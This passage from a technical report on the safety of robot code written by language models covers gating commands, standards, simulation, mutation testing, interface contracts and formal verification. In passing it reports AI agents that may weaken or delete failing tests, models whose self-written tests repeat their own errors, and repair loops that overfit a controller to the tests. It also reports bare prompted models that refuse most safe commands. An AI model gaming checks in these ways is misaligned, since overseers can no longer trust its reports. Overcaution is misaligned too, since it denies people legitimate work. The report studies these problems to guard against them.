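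Ordinary code then checks each hazard against a library of human-written templates and applies fixed rules. It rejects a command that poses a severe hazard nothing can prevent. If a critical fact is missing or no template fits, it consults the user. Otherwise it authorises the command and compiles a contract from the templates. The contract contains conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that halt the robot. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and again before and after each action.

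The researchers tested the gate on 230 commands, with GPT-4o as the model. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check plans against constraints.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0% | 12.0% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |

The models alone also blocked every unsafe command, so SafeGate's advantage over a plain prompt is that it lets useful work through. With 100 unsafe commands tested and none allowed, the true rate of allowing them could still be about 3%. On ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask, SafeGate asked only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. SafeGate also blocked everything in 30 more simulated scenarios, but all were hazardous, so a system that refused every command would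 have done equally well. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the tests on a real robot.

The fixed rules make SafeGate's decisions repeatable, but they act only on hazards that a language model has listed. If the model omits a hazard, no rule fires and the gate authorises the command. SafeGate also evaluates requests and plans, not the code that carries them out. The command "Bring me the cup" and its plan are both safe, so they would pass even if the program mixed up the camera's and the base's coordinate frames. The monitor might halt the robot after the action, but a single fast movement can begin and end between two checks. SafeGate therefore guards against dangerous requests, but other layers have to catch most of the defects described in the earlier sections.

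### What standards and law require

ISO 10218:2025 has no separate rules for programs written by a language model. The integrator must assess the risks of the whole application and validate its safety functions, whoever wrote the program. The standard also lets a person test a program in manual mode, at no more than 250 millimetres per second, while holding a switch that stops the arm when released. This test is practical for a program that stays in use for months, but hardly for code as policy, where a model writes a new program for each task. The standard gives no specific rule for when a generated program changes the application enough to need a new risk assessment.

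The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts the tools that engineers use to write safety software into three classes. T1 tools, such as a plain text editor, produce nothing that contributes to the executable code. T2 tools help with testing, so they can miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the executable code.

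By that definition, a model that writes part of a safety function looks like a T3 tool. Engineers must document the tool, assess how it could fail, and have either evidence that it conforms to its specification or a way to control its failures. They must also qualify each new version. A language model fits these requirements badly because it has no specification of correct output, may answer the same prompt differently twice, and may change when its provider updates it. The alternative is to treat the model as a programmer and apply the standard's full reviews and tests to the code. The 2010 edition predates such models and does not specify which approach to use. These tool rules do not apply to a task script outside the safety functions.

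Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, software that performs a safety function can itself be a safety component. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against corruption, and the machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" need an outside assessment.

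Code does not seem to need that assessment just because a model wrote it, since a program that nobody has changed since it was written does not evolve. An agent that rewrites a robot's safety checks while the robot is in service comes closer to needing the assessment, but the program it produces may contain no machine learning, and the regulation does not directly address this case.

Its rule on "substantial modification" may matter more. Someone who changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a hazard or increases a risk, and new protective measures are needed as a result. The change can be purely digital, so a generated script that makes an arm swing beyond its fence could qualify. It is less clear that the change was unplanned if the manufacturer sold the arm as one that customers program in plain language.

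### When cutting the power is dangerous

Most of this protection was developed for caged industrial arms, for which stopping is nearly always the safe response. Opening the gate cuts power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. But stopping can still be dangerous, since a vacuum gripper may drop its load and brakes can hold a trapped person in place.

A multirotor drone falls when its motors stop. The Orlando drones weighed about a kilogram each. Ignoring air resistance, one that falls 10 metres hits the ground at 14 metres per second with about 97 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 35 times that of the Franka arm moving at 1 metre per second. After the collisions in Orlando, the pilot judged pausing the show more dangerous than continuing it, given the steps involved and the planned flight paths. The remaining drones finished the show and landed safely.

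Whether a drone's fallback is to hover, land or return home, it needs working motors, sensors and software to keep the drone flying. If the generated code runs inside the flight controller, a software crash may disable the fallback too. It is safer to run the code on a separate computer that can only send requests to a tested autopilot, which can reject them and land the drone by itself.

Legged robots have the same problem, but they operate closer to people. A humanoid that loses power can fall on anyone next to it. Its watchdog should instead make it sit or lower itself slowly, but this requires a working balance controller. If the fault is in that controller, the only good option may be to keep people at least the robot's height away.

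Hobby arms often have neither brakes nor a safety controller. Pulling the plug may be the only way to stop one in an emergency, and the arm then drops under its own weight. These arms are light, which limits the harm, but their owners sit beside them and can give a coding agent full control of the motors. Owners can cheaply reduce the risk by adding a stop button to the motor supply, within reach of someone outside the arm's path, and a support to catch the arm when the power is cut.

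## Tests that run the code

Testing aims to find defects in the code before the robot works near people. Engineers usually test robot software in stages, starting with single functions on a laptop and ending with the real robot. Each stage costs more and covers fewer cases than the one before it, but includes more of the real system.

| Test | Units and frames | Timing | Concurrency | Safety limits |
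|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test of one function | Wrong conversions, if the expected value has an independent source | None | None | Limits inside that function |
| Runtime test of communicating nodes | Disagreements between nodes | Large delays only | Deadlocks, and races by luck | Commands over the limit, on the paths the test triggers |
| Simulation | Motion to the wrong place, unless the simulator contains the same mistake | Few, because simulated time may wait for the program | Faults that need a known sequence of events | Excess speed or contact, if the test measures them |
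| Hardware-in-the-loop test | As in simulation | Delays on the robot's own computer | More races, because the thread timing is realistic | As in simulation |
| First motion at reduced speed | Wrong mountings, axes and scales | Few, because low speed hides them | Only frequent faults | Few, because low speed hides them |

### Unit tests

A unit test calls one function and compares the result with an expected value. For the overhead camera described earlier, a good test gives the function the cup's position in the camera frame, (0.10, 0.05, 0.75), and checks that it returns (0.45, −0.10, 0.05) in the base frame. This catches a missing transform and the dropped minus sign that sends the gripper to the wrong side. A test with the cup in the middle of the image would miss the sign error.

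The expected position in a test has to come from a tape measure. If the model calculates that position with the same formula it used in the function, any mistake in the formula will also be in the test, and the test will pass.

Unit tests miss the starved control loop and the frozen service call, and they also tend to cover few of the situations in which a function runs. According to *Avis*, ArduPilot and PX4 unit-test the code that handles sensor failures but do not check it comprehensively across environments. Sensor bugs made up 20% of the reported bugs in the paper's sample and 40% of those that crashed the vehicle.

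Many robotics teams write few tests. Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, in *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (2020), interviewed 12 practitioners. One said that writing tests can take longer than writing the code, and two described pressure from clients or sponsors to deliver quickly. A language model can write dozens of tests in minutes, which saves much of that time but makes the quality of the tests matter more.

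### Runtime tests of communicating nodes

A runtime test starts the software and checks what it does. In ROSTrans, more than half of all attempts built but then failed at this stage. Most of the tests launch the node as a separate process and use a helper node to communicate with it, with a time limit on each exchange. Zhao and colleagues run every test without network access so that tests running in parallel cannot receive one another's messages.

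A test like this can catch the frozen service call, the most dangerous of the four defects ranked earlier. The helper node simulates the arm. It sends the start command, reports a person nearby and checks that a stop command arrives within half a second. The start command deadlocks the node under test, so no stop command arrives and the test fails. If the test reports the person without starting the arm first, the node responds normally and the test passes despite the defect.

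The helper can also record every speed the node publishes and fail the test if one exceeds the limit. It can compare positions before and after a change of frame, though only 7.4% of the test suites in ROSTrans check transforms. Delays are harder to reveal on a developer's workstation, because it is faster and less busy than the robot's computer. Race detectors and deliberately delayed messages help reveal faults that an ordinary run would miss.

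Robustness tests send abnormal inputs, such as an infinite speed or a reading from a broken sensor. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison et al., 2018) describes an automatic system for running these tests. Over five years, the system found hundreds of bugs in 17 real robots, autonomy systems and robotics libraries.

Engineers can also replay sensor data recorded on a real robot. This gives the program realistic noise, but the recording doesn't respond to what the program does. If a sign error made `PersonFollower` steer away from the person, the replayed images would still show the person.

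### What simulation can find

In software-in-the-loop simulation, the control software runs on an ordinary computer and exchanges sensor readings and motor commands with a simulated robot. ArduPilot's documentation describes this as the kind of simulation its developers use most, and the project's automatic tests run on it.

Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), tested the common belief that robot bugs appear only on real robots. They searched ArduPilot's history up to October 2017 and identified 228 bug fixes in its software for copters, planes and rovers. They then worked out what it would take to trigger each bug. They had expected most to be impractical to reproduce in simulation.

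| What the bug needs | Bugs out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 |
| Concurrent events | 13 |
| Environmental conditions, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

A bug can appear in more than one row, so at least 183 bugs (80%) needed no special hardware, concurrent events or environmental conditions. Of the ten hardware bugs, four affected only lights and sounds.

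Only six of the bugs crashed the program or were likely to, while 205 changed how the vehicle behaved. A simulation test therefore has to check the vehicle's behavior, because a test that checks only whether the software is still running would miss nearly all of the bugs.

Timperley and colleagues built a tool called Houston that sends a simulated vehicle a series of commands and checks its state after each one. One bug it can detect came from a missing `break` statement, which let the program continue from one command's code into the next. When an operator sent the parachute command to a disarmed copter, the copter armed itself and spun a motor. On a real copter, the propeller could injure someone's fingers. Houston can expose the fault with two commands, one to disarm the copter and one to release the parachute.

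This is good evidence that simulation can reproduce most of the recorded bugs in ArduPilot, but weaker evidence that a team would find them. The researchers already knew about each bug, and they demonstrated Houston on only three. More than a third of the bugs appear only in a particular configuration, which someone has to think of testing. Timperley and colleagues also acknowledge that simple bugs may dominate their sample because they are easier to report and fix.

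The ExoMars lander crashed in October 2016, at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators later reproduced the crash in simulation, but by then they knew which circumstances to simulate.

The result may also apply less well to robot arms than to drones flying in open air, because an arm's work largely involves contact, which is hard to simulate accurately.

Simulation is good for finding errors in units and coordinate frames, because a wrong number makes the simulated robot visibly move to the wrong place. It fails to catch a mistake that the simulator and the program share. If both read the same incorrect camera position from a file, the simulated gripper will reach the cup but the real one will miss.

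Simulation is much worse at revealing timing problems. ArduPilot's automatic tests run the simulated clock at ten times normal speed. At that rate, a calculation that takes 20 milliseconds spans 200 milliseconds of simulated time if the simulator keeps running meanwhile, and none if it waits for the result. Neither matches the delay the calculation would cause on a real vehicle.

### Why developers distrust simulation

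Five of the practitioners Afzal and colleagues interviewed said simulators were not realistic enough for testing. One thought simulation was unlikely to reveal bugs found in the field. The ArduPilot counts contradict this, at least for that software.

*A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate survey of 82 developers, about 85% of whom had used simulation for testing. But 28 had decided against using a simulator for at least one project. Of those, 15 cited a lack of time or resources and 15 cited a lack of realism, and respondents could give both reasons.

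Of the 42 developers who had tried to include simulation in their automated tests, 33 ran into problems. One team had to connect a physical display to a server before the simulator would run properly. Others complained that the same test gave different results each time, so a developer couldn't tell whether a change had fixed a bug or the bug had just not appeared in that run.

The survey dates from November 2019. Coding agents can now write much of the set-up code, which weakens the objection about time. The objection about realism is harder to answer, because a simulator contains only what someone thought to put in it. One interviewee described sensors that began to malfunction at −30 °C, which nobody on the team had anticipated.

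Developers also struggle to define a correct result. For example, they may have to decide whether a robot that stops 5 centimetres from its target has failed. Safety tests can often avoid that question. A test can fail whenever the arm moves faster than 0.25 metres per second with a simulated person in reach, regardless of how well the arm did its job.

### The real controller and the first motion

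In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the control software runs on the robot's own computer while a separate machine simulates the physics. Afzal, Katz and colleagues write in *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* that this is usually slower and more expensive than running everything on one machine, but it can test how the software works with the robot's electronics.

This is the first stage at which `PersonFollower` would take its real 300 milliseconds per image. The simulator must run in real time and send images at the real rate for the test to show the effects of that delay. The test still cannot reveal a camera mounted two centimetres from the position set in the code, because it uses no real camera.

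The code's assumptions about the hardware can only be checked on the real robot. The first motion should be small and slow, with an empty gripper, nobody within reach and a person at the stop button. A useful first test is to command a 5-centimetre move along each axis in turn and measure the result with a ruler. A wrong direction indicates a sign or frame error, and a wrong distance indicates a unit error.

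Even these tests can hurt someone. One person Afzal and colleagues interviewed described an arm that behaved unexpectedly and hit the tester's knee. At 0.25 metres per second, an arm moves 25 centimetres in the second it may take someone to react, so the tester needs to stand well outside its reach.

Low speed makes the test safer but hides timing errors. With images up to 1.3 seconds old and the braking assumed earlier, `PersonFollower` needs 1.55 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. At 0.25 metres per second it needs

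0.25 × 1.3 + 0.25² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.34 metres.

If a person stands one metre ahead, the robot passes the slow test by stopping 66 centimetres short of them, but hits them at full speed. The engineer should therefore measure the delay during the slow test and use it to calculate the stopping distance at full speed.

Tests can fail to reveal missing speed limits for a similar reason. If the robot's controller caps speed during the test, a program that requests 1 metre per second looks the same as one that requests 0.25. Someone has to read the log of requested speeds to see the difference.

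### A controller repaired until it passed

Language models can use test failures to repair generated code. Tripathi and colleagues had five models write navigation controllers for a simulated robot, first on a flat map and then in Webots, a three-dimensional physics simulator. If a controller failed, another model received the test report and edited the code or added rules to the prompt. Each model had five independent runs of up to 20 rounds.

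| Model | Flat map: passed at first attempt | Flat map: all five runs passed by | Webots: passed at first attempt | Webots: all five runs passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 5 | Round 15 | 0 of 5 | Round 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 5 | Round 7 | 3 of 5 | Round 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 of 5 | Round 5 | 0 of 5 | Round 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 of 5 | Round 6 | 3 of 5 | Round 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | Round 5 | 3 of 5 | Round 3 |

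Between zero and three of five runs succeeded on the first attempt, but every run eventually passed. The models tested are now old, and current ones would probably need fewer rounds.

The tests checked individual functions, confirmed that planned paths avoided obstacles, and ran the controller to see whether it reached the goal without a collision. A pass shows only that the controller can do this on the map and from the starting point tested, with obstacles that stay still.

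The test result is much weaker evidence of how the controller would perform on other maps, because the same tests were used to repair the controller and to evaluate it. In one run, the controller kept getting stuck, so the repair model added a rule that starts a 40-step "unstick" mode after 25 steps without progress. Those step counts suited that map, but in a narrower corridor the same manoeuvre might steer the robot into a wall. A stronger test would repair the controller on one set of maps and evaluate it on another that neither model had seen.

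Repairing code to pass a fixed set of tests also carries any bad judgment in the tests into the code. One test, a coding rule, rejected controllers that raised a runtime error. On a real robot, stopping with an error may be the right response to an impossible sensor reading, but a controller that did so would fail this test.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

If a model mistakes the unit of `turn()` for degrees when it is radians, it writes `turn(30)` and then a test that expects 30. The test passes because it repeats the mistake, and the robot spins almost five times. More tests from the same model may add nothing, since they can all contain the same mistake.

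Tests that an agent writes for its own code can also be incomplete. García-Carrasco and colleagues, whose agents wrote control programs for pumps and tanks, call the resulting passes "false greens". In one example, a pump has to start when the level falls below 30, stop when it rises above 80, and keep its current state in between. An agent may test one low level and one high level, see both tests pass, and never check a level between 30 and 80.

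GPT-5.4-mini passed the hidden tests in 10 of 15 runs when it submitted code without tools for testing it, and in 8 of 15 when it could run its own tests first. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that self-testing helped this model. Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, passed 4 of 15 in both conditions. It passed 8 when it could resubmit after learning whether the hidden tests had passed, and 10 when it also saw the details of failures. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that some models repair code better than they check it.

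An agent that can edit its tests may weaken or delete any that fail. A simple remedy is to keep the tests where the model cannot change them, as ROSTrans does.

Tests may be poor even if the model being tested cannot edit them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, helped write the tests for ROSTrans. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the code under test with a function that did nothing, the tests for 14 of the 108 tasks still passed. The researchers strengthened those tests until they detected the empty function. They also ran a check with non-functional content in the target files, and 103 of the 108 tasks failed as they should, but five did not.

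### Planting faults to test the tests

Replacing a function with an empty one is a simple form of mutation testing. The tester deliberately adds a small fault, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they would probably miss the same fault made by accident. Angstadt's *Injecting and Testing Faults in ArduPilot* gives instructions for a mutant that lets a manually controlled copter rotate only clockwise. A test that turns the copter only clockwise would still pass.

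Mutation testing is particularly useful for safety limits, because a program without one behaves normally until something asks for too much speed. In this invented example, a model has written a speed limit and three tests:

```python
def limit_speed(v):                    # metres per second
    return max(-0.25, min(v, 0.25))

def test_forward():
    assert limit_speed(0.10) == 0.10

def test_backward():
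    assert limit_speed(-0.20) == -0.20

def test_stop():
    assert limit_speed(0.0) == 0.0
```

The tests run every line of the function and all pass. Changing the second line to `return v` removes the limit, but all three tests still pass because none of them uses a speed above it.

A fourth test, which requests 1 metre per second and expects 0.25, catches this mutant. Other mutants need further tests. Each column below adds one test to those in the column before it. The runtime test starts the node, requests 1 metre per second in both directions and reads the speeds the node publishes.

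| Planted fault | Original three tests | Add a request for 1 m/s | Add a request for −1 m/s | Add a runtime test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function has no limit | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The function has no limit in reverse | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The node never calls `limit_speed` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An error handler retries without the limit | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the test triggers the error |

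The third mutant leaves the robot without a limit, but no unit test of the function can detect this because the function itself is still correct. The last mutant is the error handler described earlier. To catch it, the test has to make the planner reject a movement and then check the speed of the retry.

Mutation testing cannot show that 0.25 is the right number, because tests that expect 0.25 will fail on any other value, even if 0.25 is wrong. For the same reason, it doesn't expose a misunderstanding about units that the code and tests share. Those values need to be checked against a source outside the code, such as a measurement or the robot's manual.

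Running time is another constraint, because the tests have to run again for every mutant. Unit tests add little time, but running 100 mutants through a two-minute simulation takes more than three hours. It makes sense to start with faults that could hurt someone, such as removed limits, reversed signs, skipped transforms and deleted stop commands.

### The best run and the typical run

Drone-Bench, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, compares a model's best run with its average run. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* (2026) describes how 15 models wrote software for a small indoor drone that had to find and follow a person in an office.

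The models wrote programs because steering the drone directly worked badly. In a forum discussion, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, Andon Labs explained that models were very poor at choosing one action at a time, such as "go forward 3m", and that this method made the drone far too slow to follow anyone.

The benchmark divides the job into five tasks: build a map from video, locate the drone on that map, fly between rooms, detect the person, and follow them. For each task, the standard to beat was an algorithm that Andon Labs' staff had developed with coding agents.

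Over ten simulations, the best run reached that standard on four of the five tasks. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, reached it on only three when Andon Labs averaged its runs. Across models, the best run was about six months of progress ahead of the average run. This gap is expected because a program that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten runs. Even the average is too generous a measure of safety, because the worst run may injure someone.

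Andon Labs also flew Fable 5's software on a real drone. It detected and followed a person better than the standard algorithms did, but it could not fly between rooms. Mistakes in the map caused mistakes in the drone's estimated position and route, and the drone flew into a wall that the software had identified as a doorway. Separate scores for mapping, position estimation and flying do not show how errors in one part affect the others, so the parts need to be tested together. Anthropic notes that the drones flew slowly in a single office, which makes the experiment easier than many real uses.

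The same project offers some evidence that simple simulations are useful. In one run, Fable 5 built its own flat, overhead version of the office and tested its following code there before submitting it. The simulation differed from the real test environment, but it exposed some easy bugs.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a program fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

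(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the approximation gives 30%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten perfect demonstrations therefore don't rule out a program that fails one time in four. Thirty don't rule out one that fails one time in ten, which would mean ten failures a day for a robot that does the task 100 times a day. The same formula gives the three million hours needed to demonstrate performance level d.

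The rule also gives an upper limit on the success rate of a program that fails every run. The smallest model that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested passed none of its 60 runs, so its success rate is probably below 3/60, or 5%. They report an upper limit of 6% because they used a slightly different kind of interval.

The runs must be independent and resemble real use, so the objects, lighting, starting positions, message delays and people's movements need to vary as they would at work. If a simulator repeats the same scene with the same random numbers, 300 runs provide no more evidence than one. Unexpected contact and excessive speed count as failures. After any repair to the program, the count of runs restarts from zero.

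Choosing the best of several versions can make a program look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a program, each of which fails 12% of the time, and runs each one 30 times. Any given version has only a 2% chance of completing all 30 runs without a failure, but there is a 35% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. The rule would then put that version's failure rate below 10%, when it is actually 12%. To avoid this, the engineer can pick a version from the first set of runs, leave it unchanged, and count only the failures in a new set.

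## Static checks and code review

A test exposes only the faults it triggers. Static checks and code review examine the program text, so they can also find faults in an error handler that no test has run.

### Interface contracts

In many ROS bugs, each node does what its programmer intended and the fault lies between them. An interface contract is a file in which a module declares what it sends and what it needs. A checker compares the files before anyone starts the robot. For the overhead camera and the planner, with invented values, the comparison might look like this:

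| Field | Camera node sends | Planner needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message type | Position with a time and frame label | The same | Match |
| Unit | Metres | Metres | Match |
| Frame | `camera` | `base` | Conflict, unless a transform connects them |
| Rate | 10 per second | At least 5 per second | Match |
| Delivery | Best effort | Reliable | Conflict |

With best-effort delivery, the sender does not resend lost messages. ROS 2 does not pass messages from a best-effort sender to a receiver set to require reliable delivery. It logs a warning, and both programs keep running. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *ECM Contracts*, and the receiver got none of 80 messages, compared with 79 when the settings matched.

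Their contracts also cover exclusive control of hardware, permissions, recovery from errors and changes between versions. To test whether such contracts predict real faults, the researchers used ROBUST, the collection of 221 ROS bugs. Most were build, firmware or single-module faults, which comparing interfaces could not reveal, so 32 bugs were left to score. The researchers wrote contracts from the modules' published interfaces and ran a checker whose rules they had finalized beforehand. A prediction counted only if the checker also identified the right kind of conflict.

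The checker predicted 10 of the 32 bugs (31%). Comparing only message types and delivery settings, a check that ROS tools already perform, predicted two. On another 16 bugs, from ROS 2, the checker predicted ten and the simpler comparison three. When the researchers removed the mismatch from each of these 16, the checker raised no false alarms. It also accepted five of six real repairs by developers.

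Six of the ten ROBUST predictions concerned version changes. For instance, a bridge to drone autopilots had renamed a channel from `gps` to `global_position`, which breaks any program that still listens for the old name. The other four concerned mismatches in message contents, including conversions between ROS's axes (east, north, up) and the autopilot's (north, east, down).

Many of the missed bugs came from channel names that developers set in a launch file, the script that starts the nodes, so neither module's interface contained the mistake. A few others depended on whether a joint could reach a position. The checker also predicted none of the faults in how modules recover from errors, because these appear only while the robot runs.

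Ten bugs are less than 5% of ROBUST. The researchers knew about each bug when they wrote the contracts, so a team that writes its contracts in advance might do worse. Contracts look most useful for faults that other tools don't check for. On the ROS 2 bugs, the checker predicted two of four conflicts in which two programs claimed the same hardware, and the simpler checks predicted none. Qin and colleagues reproduced one such conflict by having two programs send velocity commands to one simulated robot. The robot advanced at most 8 centimetres in four seconds and sometimes turned more than 80 degrees, whereas with a single program it advanced at least 37 centimetres in the same time.

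### Matching names is not understanding frames

The checker compares the names of frames and units. For example, it reports a conflict if one module declares `base_link` and another declares `camera`. In one demonstration, a program that ignored this mismatch aimed 1.30 metres away from the correct point.

But the names can match while the geometry is wrong. Suppose a node leaves out a minus sign when converting the cup's position and labels the result `base`. The planner's contract also specifies `base`, so the check passes and the gripper goes to the wrong side of the table. A similar error occurs if somebody bumps the camera after measuring its position. The checker can also miss conflicts involving custom names, because it compares any name outside its built-in table letter by letter. The unit and frame checkers described earlier follow values through the code and would catch some of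 these errors, though not a bumped camera.

Qin and colleagues' prototype also treats every contract as true. In a single trial, one of the researchers took 24 minutes to write a contract for a grasping module. A language model could draft one much faster, but the frame declared in the contract has to come from a source outside the code, just as the expected value in a unit test does.

### A rule written for one robot

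General-purpose analysis tools don't know that `go_to` moves an arm. A team can tell them. This invented check reads a Python program without running it and reports every call to `go_to` that sets no maximum speed:

```python
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Call) and getattr(node.func, "attr", "") == "go_to":
        if "max_speed" not in [k.arg for k in node.keywords]:
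            print("line", node.lineno, "moves the arm without a speed limit")
```

A static check rule finds the error handler described earlier, which retries a movement without the limit, and nobody has to make the planner fail to expose it. Similar rules could flag a blocking service call inside a callback, or a speed calculation that divides by a fixed time.

Code can easily evade such rules by accident. This rule accepts `max_speed=5`, and it misses a program that stores `go_to` under another name and calls it by that name. But the check takes only milliseconds, so it suits code as policy, where nobody reads the program before it runs. Liang and colleagues' software rejected programs that contained import statements or calls to `exec`. A rule about speed limits could run at the same point and would protect people as well as the computer.

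### Proving that a robot stops

Formal verification proves a statement about every possible input, within a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings. Take the requirement that a robot's speed must be zero within 100 milliseconds of a lost signal. A control loop that runs every 20 milliseconds could implement it with this invented function:

```python
def command(now, last_message, wanted):    # times in milliseconds
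    if now - last_message >= 80:
        return 0.0
    return wanted
```

A verifier can prove that the function returns zero whenever the last message is at least 80 milliseconds old, whatever the three inputs are. Proving that the commanded speed is zero within 100 milliseconds of the last message also requires assuming that the loop runs every 20 milliseconds. If the last message arrived at time t, the first cycle at or after t + 80 milliseconds then starts no later than t + 100 milliseconds, and the commanded speed is zero from that cycle until another message arrives.

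The robot, however, is still moving at 1 metre per second and, with the braking assumed earlier, needs another half second to stop. It stops 600 milliseconds after the last message, having travelled 35 centimetres. The requirement as written is not met, even though the proof is correct, because the proof covers only the command and not the robot's motion.

Other assumptions can fail too. A slow callback on the same thread delays the loop, as in `PersonFollower`. A camera node that keeps resending an old image makes the signal appear current. The motor driver may not carry out a command.

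A proof can cover braking if its model includes the physics. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents an open-source library of reusable theorems in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every proof. The theorems cover topics such as safe sets, which are sets of states that a system cannot leave once it is inside. For a mobile robot, the safe set could be all the states in which the free distance ahead exceeds the stopping distance. The theorem would still depend on a measured braking rate, and a rate measured on a dry floor may not hold on a wet one.

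### A verified stop on a real robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025, *Safe-ROS*) built and verified a stop function for a four-wheeled inspection robot intended for nuclear sites. Ordinary ROS software steers the robot. A separate one-rule program monitors the lidar and triggers a stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A small relay node then replaces every velocity command with zero.

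The researchers checked the rule with a model checker and proved that whenever the program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. The proof sets no time limit because this model checker cannot express time. It also does not show that the robot physically stops, since the program records "stopped" immediately after sending the order and would do so even if the robot had no brakes.

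The paper includes a proof that the relay node outputs zero whenever the program has requested a stop. The proof is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and covers a hand-written model of the node, which may differ from the Python code that runs. The paper describes normal driving as resuming when the stop signals cease, but in the Dafny model only a new message can clear the stop.

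Neither proof covers the 5-centimetre threshold. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and the same braking as before, a robot must be moving at less than about 0.3 metres per second to stop within 5 centimetres. The published code compares the threshold with the smallest lidar reading, and a lidar normally measures from the sensor, not the robot's bumper. The lidar, ROS and the operating system are also unverified.

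Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and also tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory, where they moved obstacles into its path. It stopped every time. The proofs are still useful because they rule out mistakes in the logic of the rule and the relay, leaving distances, delays and sensors for the tests to check.

### Proofs of generated controllers

In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write Java controllers for a ground robot that turns away from obstacles, a robot that searches for a gas leak, and the safety system of an underwater vehicle. Their software, FORGE, translates each program into mathematical models and passes these to three verifiers. Dafny checks that individual functions meet their specifications. FDR4 looks for endless internal loops and for states in which the controller can no longer respond.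 Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks rules that must hold in every state. When a proof fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for Claude's next attempt.

| Condition | Runs that passed all three verifiers |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 0 of 30 |
| Feedback from compiling and translating only | 0 of 15 |
| Feedback from the verifiers as well | 15 of 15, in two or three rounds |

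The zeros do not mean that the model wrote 45 dangerous controllers. In the single attempts, all ten programs for the gas-leak robot failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot used a word that the verification tools reserve. One of the faults that only Isabelle found was a final state with no way out, which was harmless in the Java program. The middle row is better evidence because its programs compiled and translated cleanly but still failed at least one proof every time. Feedback from the verifiers fixed them.

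The templates in an early version of FORGE sometimes gave Dafny the statement "true" to prove, a proof that always succeeds but establishes nothing. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added a check for empty proofs. Zhao and colleagues similarly had to strengthen tests that an empty function could pass.

The translation is the weakest step, because nobody has proved that the models mean the same as the Java code. Wei and colleagues describe the output as evidence for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined". The models describe the controller's own states and events but leave out ROS's executor, so a proof that the controller cannot deadlock would not cover the service call that freezes a node.

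Industrial controllers are easier to verify. A programmable logic controller, the kind of computer that runs conveyors and presses, repeats a fixed cycle: it reads inputs, runs its program and writes outputs. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) reports that PLCverif, a verification tool developed at CERN, has been in production since 2019. It also describes a newer tool, ESBMC-PLC+, that models timers cycle by cycle, which is necessary to prove the 100-millisecond requirement.

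### Do models make proofs cheap?

Proving a program correct used to take more work than writing it. In *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) cite a project that needed 8.9 lines of proof for each line of code. The LLMs they tested did much better on small proofs than on large ones, and sometimes repeated the same step endlessly.

Models have since taken over much of this work. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote the correctness proof for part of a compiler. The researchers gave guidance and reviewed the result but wrote none of the proof directly. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step procedure that Claude Code used to verify more than thirty published algorithms, some of them hard. FORGE's checks took about 2 to 15 minutes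 per controller, not counting the time the model spent writing.

A wrong proof does little harm because the proof checker rejects it, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the checker can't detect a specification that misstates the requirement. As with tests, a model can write its own misunderstanding into the specification and then correctly prove that the program meets it. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) notes that turning a requirement into a form the tools accept still takes experts in formal methods.

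Even a team without a proof specialist can now realistically verify a small stop function or speed limiter, provided that someone who knows the robot reads the statement being proved and its assumptions. This takes minutes for a ten-line function. A full task script that involves cameras and physical contact is still a poor candidate for verification, since most of what can go wrong lies in the assumptions.

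### What a merged change proves

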